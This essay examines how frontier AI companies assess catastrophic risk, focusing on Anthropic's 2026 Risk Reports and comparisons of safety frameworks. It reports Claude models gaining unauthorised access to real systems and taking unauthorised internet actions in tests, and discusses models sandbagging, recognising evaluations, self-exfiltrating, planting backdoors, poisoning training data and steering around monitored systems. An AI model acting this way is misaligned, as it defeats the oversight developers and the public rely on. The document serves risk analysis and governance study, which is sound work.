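# How frontier AI developers assess catastrophic risk inside their own companies

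## What a catastrophic-risk assessment does

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each assesses internally whether its own models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Each also publishes a policy, or safety framework, that describes the assessment process and the protections that should follow from it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have done comparable work for decades, but AI companies started in 2023, and most of the disasters they assess have never happened.

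### The basic terms

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this definition for AI to the broader one in ISO 31000, a general management standard that counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives as risk, including welcome effects.

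A probability means little without a time period, so *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) expresses risk as probability times severity per unit of time. One of its invented examples has a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage, which is an expected loss of $5 million a year. A one-in-100,000 chance per year of losing $500 billion has the same expected loss, but few people would think the two equally tolerable. That is a good reason, with catastrophes, to fix the size of the harm first and then ask how probable it is.

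A threat model describes a route from an AI system to a particular harm. In one from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model supplies the expertise that a novice with basic technical training lacks, and the novice carries out a terrorist attack with a known biological or chemical agent. A capability threshold marks the point on such a route at which the developer must take new measures. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives that novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could for instance help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

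Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon has a high inherent risk. Its residual risk may still be low if filters stop nearly all such requests and thieves cannot copy the model, but tests of the model alone cannot establish this without evidence about the filters and the security.

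Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to what already exists. If a rival already offers an unfiltered model that gives attackers the same help, the developer's model has a small marginal risk, even when the total risk is large.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation decides in advance to accept. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over five years, if the years are independent, that limit would permit a 41% chance of at least one such event.

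Finally, internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, as when an engineer has an unreleased model write company code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates it from research, where models run in sealed-off computing environments, and from release to customers. Internal deployment can create risk before any customer sees the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that systems used heavily inside an AI company may have the opportunity to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety.

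### Five tasks

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, measures them, projects how they may change, tests them against stress scenarios, and has someone outside management review the result.

Identifying risks means looking for unfamiliar dangers as well as known ones. For this, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful behaviour without a fixed set of categories. They give the example of a model that can read very long inputs, which might pick up dangerous knowledge from documents a user supplies. An assessor who looked only at what the model learned in training would miss that knowledge.

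Assessors measure the model's abilities, the strength of the safeguards and, where possible, the probability of harm. Nuclear engineers combine event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial fault, with fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. They assign a probability to each branch and combine the branches into a risk estimate for the whole plant.

A measurement describes one model at one time, but some protections, especially security against skilled thieves, take a long time to build. Developers therefore also need to predict what later models will be able to do. Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of their risk work before the final training run starts, using scaling laws (regularities that link a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it) to predict which thresholds the new model will cross.

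A stress scenario is a severe but plausible set of events. For example, thieves might copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in the same month that users find a way around its filters. The developer then asks whether its remaining protections would hold. Banks and insurers routinely run such exercises on themselves.

Review matters because the people who assess a model often work for the people who want to release it. For this reason, internal auditors in listed companies usually report to a committee of the board. Outside auditors add expertise the company lacks. Campos and colleagues argue that without regular independent checks, risk management can quickly become performative.

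### What counts as catastrophic

All of this presupposes some idea of how bad an event has to be, and on that the main definitions differ enormously.

In its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately adopts no legal cut-off. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, covered hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severe harm to "many individuals". The 2025 version is more specific about the number of people. It counts an event as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

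California law sets a far lower threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the harm must also come from a single incident involving one of several listed kinds of model conduct. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also lowered its threshold from 100 to more than 50 when it amended its frontier AI law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

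OpenAI therefore uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts California's figures for legal purposes, while the company keeps its own higher threshold for the risks it ranks as most serious. An AI-assisted attack that badly injured 60 people could count as a catastrophe under California law, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and even further short of what Anthropic means by catastrophe.

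"Fundamental destabilization" covers harms that a body count would miss, such as people gradually losing control of important institutions, but nobody can calculate whether an event qualifies. The Californian rule is easy to apply, but its single-incident condition leaves out damage that accumulates through thousands of small events. Disasters that hurt 50 people are more common than disasters that hurt thousands, so a risk that is "low" by one definition may be considerable by another. Two companies' assurances are therefore hard to compare until both have stated their thresholds.

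### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea of a published framework in 2023. Anthropic issued the first version of its policy on 19 September that year, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

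All twelve documents describe protections for released models, nine contain capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development. The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. METR also found outliers, including Cohere, which concentrates on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

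Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's reached its ninth version in July 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), the most detailed comparison so far, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from the framework of Campos and colleagues, which adapts practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A practice that a company left out earned 0%, a bare mention 10%, a moderately developed account 50% and an exemplary one 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher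 drafted the scores for three of the four dimensions, another drafted those for governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

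| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows that a company could score 75% in governance by adopting its competitors' best practices. Few had done so: the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are failing to adopt existing governance methods, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

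Scores on some individual measures were lower than the averages. Nine companies scored 0% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the rest scored 10% or less. The median score was 6% for protections against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. None of the study's four dimensions is devoted to projecting future risk or to stress scenarios, so the study is a poor guide to how well companies do either.

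The scores are based on documents, so a company with good habits and a thin framework would do badly, while a company that broke its promises could do well. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report that its framework had promised. They checked whether a company described a process, but could not tell whether the process was any good. The benchmark comes from the same organisation, SaferAI, which had also helped G42 with its framework. The Anthropic score is for a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026. The ranking is probably less reliable than the finding that nearly all twelve companies share the same gaps.

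One shared feature is a reliance on marginal risk. Anthropic's 2025 version allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor had already released equally dangerous capabilities without them. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025, and Meta's most serious threshold applies only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. But if one company lowers its standards, the baseline drops for all the others too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed standards could put careful companies at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on. Both points are sound, and together they support common rules.

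### Thresholds without a number

No company in the study scored above 22% on defining a risk tolerance. Several specify a level of harm, but none of the twelve says what probability of such an event it would accept. OpenAI names thousands of deaths, and xAI names more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

The omission matters because when a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer must strengthen its safeguards, and whether the stronger safeguards are sufficient depends on how much risk the developer is prepared to leave in place. Campos and colleagues explain that any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the standard that the safeguards must meet determine the third. A company that publishes no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it accepts, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

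Companies that set qualitative risk thresholds instead of numerical ones do so partly for technical reasons. Campos and colleagues give an invented example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and its developer then needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They concede that linking the test score to that probability is hard with present methods. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate frequencies. Companies also want room to adjust. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds for their "important flexibility" while understanding of the field is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

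In aviation, the regulator chooses the number. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the figure for AI as well, through a democratic process, since the public would bear the harm. In the meantime, they want companies to publish their own. Companies have reasons to hesitate, since a published figure makes any later loosening visible, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create legal liability. Companies may plausibly leave the number out for these reasons, but nobody has documented this.

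Technical difficulty does not fully explain the lack of numerical risk limits. OpenAI says it already estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It then judges whether the residual risk is "within acceptable levels", but gives no figure for those levels. A company that can estimate a probability, however roughly, can also say which probability would be too high. Campos and colleagues propose an interim form of limit that requires no more than this. It describes the harmful scenario in words and sets a numerical cap only on its yearly probability. None of the twelve companies had adopted it.

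## Anthropic's company-wide risk reports

Anthropic has set no numerical risk tolerance, but it has published the most detailed assessments of any frontier developer. It issued its first Risk Report in February 2026 and a second, 186 pages long, on 14 August. Each covers the company's models as a group and the protections around them. The format grew out of a 2025 trial in which Anthropic assessed whether a single model, Claude Opus 4, might sabotage the company's work. The trial took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*).

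### What a Risk Report must contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, requires each report to have a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model available to the public on that date. It must also cover a model that only staff use if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. Without the rule on internal models, Anthropic could leave its strongest model out of the assessment by not releasing it.

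Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Between reports, it must also publish an analysis of an individual model in some cases. One is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Another is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis. Anthropic makes that finding itself, so the deadline depends partly on how quickly its staff reach a conclusion.

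In each report, Anthropic must explain how it chose its threat models, what evidence it has about each AI model's abilities and behaviour, and how well its safeguards work. For every threat model, it must analyse the residual risk, which it calls "remaining absolute risk". It has promised to admit when an AI model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies carrying on partly by pointing to competitors, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In that case, approval also moves up from the chief executive to the board and a separate trust. Anthropic must also disclose notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

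Anthropic then has to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), it concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that a company at the frontier can pursue especially beneficial uses of AI, show that safety practices are practical and inform the world about the technology. Anthropic put no figure on the benefits or the risks and stated no risk tolerance, so the conclusion is a judgement by people whose company depends on the answer.

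### What version 3 gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. For each capability threshold, Version 3 replaced that promise with measures that Anthropic plans to take on its own and stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could stand in for the rare experts who know how to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to alert policymakers to the most worrying routes to such a weapon. It recommends that all developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or exploit a stolen model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

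The company's reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others pressed ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It also still makes some conditional promises. For example, it will delay development as needed if it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether such a condition holds.

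The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle was flexibility. The research institute GovAI was milder in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company won't follow, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

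Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023, so the collective action problem was an argument against the promise even then. The change also makes it harder for outsiders to assess the company. They could previously ask whether Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place, but now they have to judge whether its written argument is sound, so the quality of the Risk Reports matters much more.

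### Eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and its treatment of misalignment is the most formal. It defines misalignment as a property of a single computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's published principles for the model). The definition therefore includes a harmful plan that a model forms but never writes down.

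In this threat model, an AI system with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions, making severe harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this might happen.

| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Put less than full effort into safety research across many tasks |
| Targeted undermining | Sabotage particular pieces of safety research |
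| Code backdoors | Plant hidden weaknesses in software that a later misaligned model could use |
| Data poisoning | Corrupt the data on which Anthropic trains future models |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy its own weights to outside computers and operate there |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside Anthropic, out of sight of monitoring |
| Undermining other developers | Tamper with research at another well-funded AI company |
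| Undermining governments | Tamper with decisions in a major government |

Anthropic concentrated on two models: Claude Mythos 5, which it had released in restricted form, and an internal model that it calls Model 2.

### The formula

Anthropic wants to estimate the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations after safeguards are applied. It first separates out harm through routes other than the eight pathways, and harm from misalignment that someone caused deliberately, for instance by inserting corrupted data into training. It argues that both are low. It then divides the remaining misalignment, which arises on its own and acts through one of the eight pathways, into three types.

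Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Its staff have seen models misbehave, though they think the models were only trying to do well at their tasks. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs without having been noticed. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances, such as when a model works on training its successor, so tests could easily miss it.

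For each type, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

It estimates them in words.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low, in a joint rating with harm | Low, in a joint rating with probability | Low |

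Most of these ratings depend on a claim that Anthropic puts ahead of the others, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. Its evidence is that the models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without a written trace, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave. Staff have not seen a severe case of misalignment, which is good evidence that none exists if models cannot hide it, but very little evidence if they can.

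Anthropic cites four lines of evidence that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, did not show the problem. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic also reviewed how it had trained the current models and judged that the process was unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment without anyone noticing. Finally, its alignment assessment, a set of tests of how a model behaves, found no sign of it. Anthropic considers the problem only "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of either the experiments or the training review alone. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only to the extent that they could fail separately, and the comparison with earlier models and the alignment assessment both assume that testers would have noticed the problem.

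Anthropic defends its safeguards by arguing that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do lasting damage, that many of these would happen where the company is watching, that staff or software would detect at least one, and that a single detection would be enough to stop the harm. As a hypothetical example, if a model makes 20 attempts and monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is about 99%. But a model that could tell which systems Anthropic monitors would choose the others, and the 99% figure would no longer apply.

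### An example with invented numbers

Anthropic publishes no figures for its three quantities, so every number in the following example is invented. The example measures harm in expected deaths, which is the average number of deaths across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths therefore counts as one million.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated | Risk |
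|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 5% | 100,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Total | | | | 3,010 |

More than four fifths of the total comes from a kind of misalignment that nobody has observed, while the known problems, which staff can study, contribute almost nothing. The proportions depend on the numbers used, but the unobserved types will make up most of the total whenever they would do far more harm than the known ones.

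If Anthropic is wrong about covert capabilities, misalignment is more likely to have gone unnoticed, and the safeguards catch less of it. Suppose the probability of pervasive misalignment is 2%, with 90% of the harm getting through; the probability of context-dependent misalignment is 10%, with half the harm getting through; and half the harm from known misalignment also gets through. The total rises to 23,050, more than seven times the original figure. An assessor who is 90% confident in Anthropic's claim should take the weighted average of the two totals, which is about 5,000. A 10% doubt about one claim raises the estimate by two thirds, even though the assessor's best guess for each quantity hasn't changed.

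### Why the ratings rose

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage, its earlier name for the misalignment threat model, "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to known chemical and biological weapons. It rated automated research "very low" and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it raised the misalignment rating to "low". Automated research was also rated "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is.

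The misalignment rating had been rising gradually for months. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than that of previous models. In June, the system card for Mythos 5 (the safety document released with the model) rated its alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the company-wide rating was "low". The June error may have been a slip, but it suggests that little separates the two ratings in practice.

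Anthropic said in August that its claims taken together would still support a risk rating of "very low", but that it had chosen "low" because it had become less certain. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and how Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's extra caution made sense because, when it published the risk report, it had not yet examined the transcripts of the institute's test, which were some of the most relevant evidence.

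As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall rating includes that risk, so it also had to be higher than "very low" for this reason.

Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but said the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February, to Mythos Preview. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5. Staff use Model 2 internally, and the company said it had no plans to release it. thezvi suggested that Anthropic might be holding it back because it is too specialised for general customers, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors.

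Keeping Model 2 in-house removes the risk that customers will misuse it, but does little to reduce the risk from misalignment pathways, most of which involve Anthropic's own code, data and research. The public knows about Model 2 because the policy requires Anthropic to assess certain internal models. Assessments done only for product launches would probably not have covered it.

### The contractor gap

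The August report also corrected February's. Anthropic hires contractors to talk with its models and give feedback on the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where these contractors work. The Next Web's headline put the number of exchanges at 133 million.

A software setting meant for Anthropic's employees caused the failure. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that the setting switched off both the filters and the logging, so the monitoring systems never received the chats and raised no alarm. About 50,000 vetted contractors had used the platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic also learned that several contractors had exploited a weakness to get an access key to models including Mythos Preview, which ran without biological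 filters for about two weeks.

The February report listed real-time filters, monitoring and the vetting of exempted users among the protections against known biological weapons, but it did not cover the feedback platforms. Its rating of "very low but not negligible" was therefore based on the safeguards as Anthropic believed them to be. In August, the company revised the February rating to "low".

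A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how such a discovery changes an estimate. Suppose that 100 people a year try to get help with a biological weapon from the public products, and that each would have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if there were no filters. If filters remove 95% of the risk, the yearly risk is about 0.05%. Two contractors with the same intentions and no filters would add another 0.02%, raising the total by 40%. Vetting keeps the number of dangerous contractors small, but each one adds as much risk as 20 such people using the public products.

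Evidence about what happened can then lower the estimate of the damage. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Reviewers read 62 closely, and the company found no clear malicious use. How reassuring this is depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses real cases. Even a perfect search would show only that nobody exploited the gap. The people who used the platforms in February could still have exploited it, so it was right to revise the rating for that month.

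The discovery is also evidence about safeguards unrelated to contractors. Suppose an assessor thinks Anthropic's controls are equally likely to have few hidden faults or many. If a year's checks would have a 10% chance of turning up a failure like this one with few faults, and a 50% chance with many, the assessor should now think it 83% likely that there are many. Anthropic likewise said the finding made it think other undiscovered problems were more likely. The misalignment argument relies heavily on monitoring, so it should lose some credibility too, even though nobody has found a misaligned model on the contractor platforms.

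### Gaps in the list

Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that its eight pathways are enough. Bowman reports that the 2025 trial had nine, so the number is a matter of judgement. A defender could reply that the list need not be complete, because monitoring and access controls would also obstruct a route nobody had thought of.

thezvi is not persuaded, and borrows an idea from machine learning. Researchers test a model on examples that they kept out of its training, since good results on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones. Anthropic knew its eight pathways when it designed its defences. If the defences hold against those eight, that is weak evidence about a ninth. The contractor gap supports the objection, although it concerned weapons and not misalignment: the February report described many protections in detail,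 and the failure happened on platforms that it did not mention.

Anthropic also narrowed its definition of sabotage between the two reports. In February, the definition covered inadvertent sabotage, including the possibility that models would "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, it excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. The rating rose even though Anthropic was counting fewer kinds of harm. thezvi cites OpenAI's security failures in July 2026 as an example of what the new definition leaves out. Much of the harm in those failures was a side effect of models pursuing something else, and the damage reached OpenAI's training process. thezvi also finds it odd that Anthropic has no separate threat model for cyberattacks, which OpenAI ranks among its main risks.

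The division into pervasive and context-dependent misalignment has a weakness, because misalignment may spread during deployment. A model with persistent memory, or with access to much of a company's information, could pass misaligned aims to other copies of itself while at work. Misalignment that began in one narrow context could then become pervasive after testing had ended. This makes it hard to assess the risk from each type separately and add the results. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only company risk report to discuss this danger explicitly.

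### Measurement or judgement

When it introduced the Risk Reports in February, Anthropic (2026) promised that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August report does not do so in any ordinary sense. thezvi calls the report's formula an accounting identity. Misalignment must be either known or unknown, and either pervasive or not, and anyone can write an expected harm as a probability times a harm times a share. The formula would be equally true of a very dangerous model, so all the information comes from the estimates put into it.

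Verbal probabilities are poor inputs for calculating expected deaths. Two readers may agree that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" while one has 0.1% in mind and the other 2%. In the invented example above, the total is about 1,000 expected deaths at 0.1% and about 10,500 at 2%.

Anthropic admits that models may recognise the tests behind the estimates more consistently than its researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, and that they could deliberately underperform in them. The company is working on more realistic tests, but concedes that its ways of measuring whether models recognise them are imperfect. This is a particular problem for the claim about covert capabilities, since a model that had such capabilities could use them to hide that it did.

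Still, the formula is useful because it shows exactly where people disagree. thezvi accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but rejects Anthropic's view that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm. thezvi argues that if the problem has escaped detection, Anthropic has misunderstood its own model and has probably not contained the harm either. In the invented example, raising the share that gets through from 50% to 90% increases the total from 3,010 to 5,010. A critic could not have made such a specific objection if Anthropic had published only the word "low".

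The formula can organise a discussion in this way without any measurement, provided the participants can see the evidence. So far they have seen only some of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, but was based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the report with access to internal documents. Mythos 5 described the report as mostly candid, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified. Anthropic published the criticism and accepted it as fair.

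### Present models and future ones

The misalignment ratings apply only to models that existed on 15 July 2026. The assessment does consider possible harm to future models, for example if a present model poisons the data on which Anthropic will train its successor. The company did not estimate how capable or misaligned that successor might be, or whether safeguards would keep pace. thezvi would have preferred the report to include such projections, but accepted their absence because it was already so long.

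Anthropic added the coverage date in version 3.4 of its policy so that staff could be thorough without having to account for last-minute changes. Under the policy, the report's section on the future only has to set out plans for monitoring and reducing the risks.

Experience had also made Anthropic cautious about prediction. The first version of its policy required tests to leave a safety margin for models with up to six times as much effective computing power, a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more hardware. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently make such predictions with its techniques. It replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

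An assessment of current models can go out of date quickly. The February report focused on Claude Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model, and by April Anthropic was already assessing the stronger Mythos Preview. Off-cycle analyses cover such changes only once the new model exists. The August report lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A sudden change would be hard to predict, so a projection of future models might well be wrong, but even a rough one would let staff start earlier on the safeguards that take longest to put in place.

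Anthropic has to make forecasts about one threat, automated AI research, because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate.

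## Projecting the pace of AI research at Anthropic

An AI system that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. For example, a model able to help novices build weapons, or to deceive its overseers, might be developed before the company had protections ready. Partly for that reason, Anthropic has a threshold for automated research. The threshold also covers energy, robotics and weapons development, where sudden progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and a better match for its models' current strengths.

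### What counts as doubling

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as up to five times the cost of employing them.

Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The company must observe or expect double the usual rate of progress, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The "usual rate" must be both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

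Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a 9-fold "effective scale-up". Two such years would bring an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), so a company that achieved that in one year would have doubled its rate. Doubling the yearly scale-up to 18-fold would raise the rate to only about 1.3 times normal (log 18 ÷ log 9).

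In this example, if computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient within the year to reach 81, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic does not draw this conclusion, but it does warn that doubling researchers' productivity differs from doubling the rate of progress, since twice the input need not produce twice the output.

### Sixteen members of staff

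In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. By then its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, scoring too high for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

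METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed with the section's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The most important question in the employee survey was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who thought the chance was 0.1% and those who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the risk was very low.

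Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but only after sending follow-up messages to five who had at first given a different answer. Some had apparently been thinking of an easier threshold, so Anthropic had reason to check. But it did not follow up with the people whose answers were reassuring, so the follow-ups could mostly move the result only in the reassuring direction. METR also found that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure in them.

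The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Its title included "ASL 4", the next safety level in Anthropic's older policy, and employees read in the opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR doubted that employees could judge their own gains from AI even with better wording. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but people still struggle to judge their own speed. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic staff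 estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said on a podcast that same February that coding models gave perhaps a 15–20% overall speed-up.

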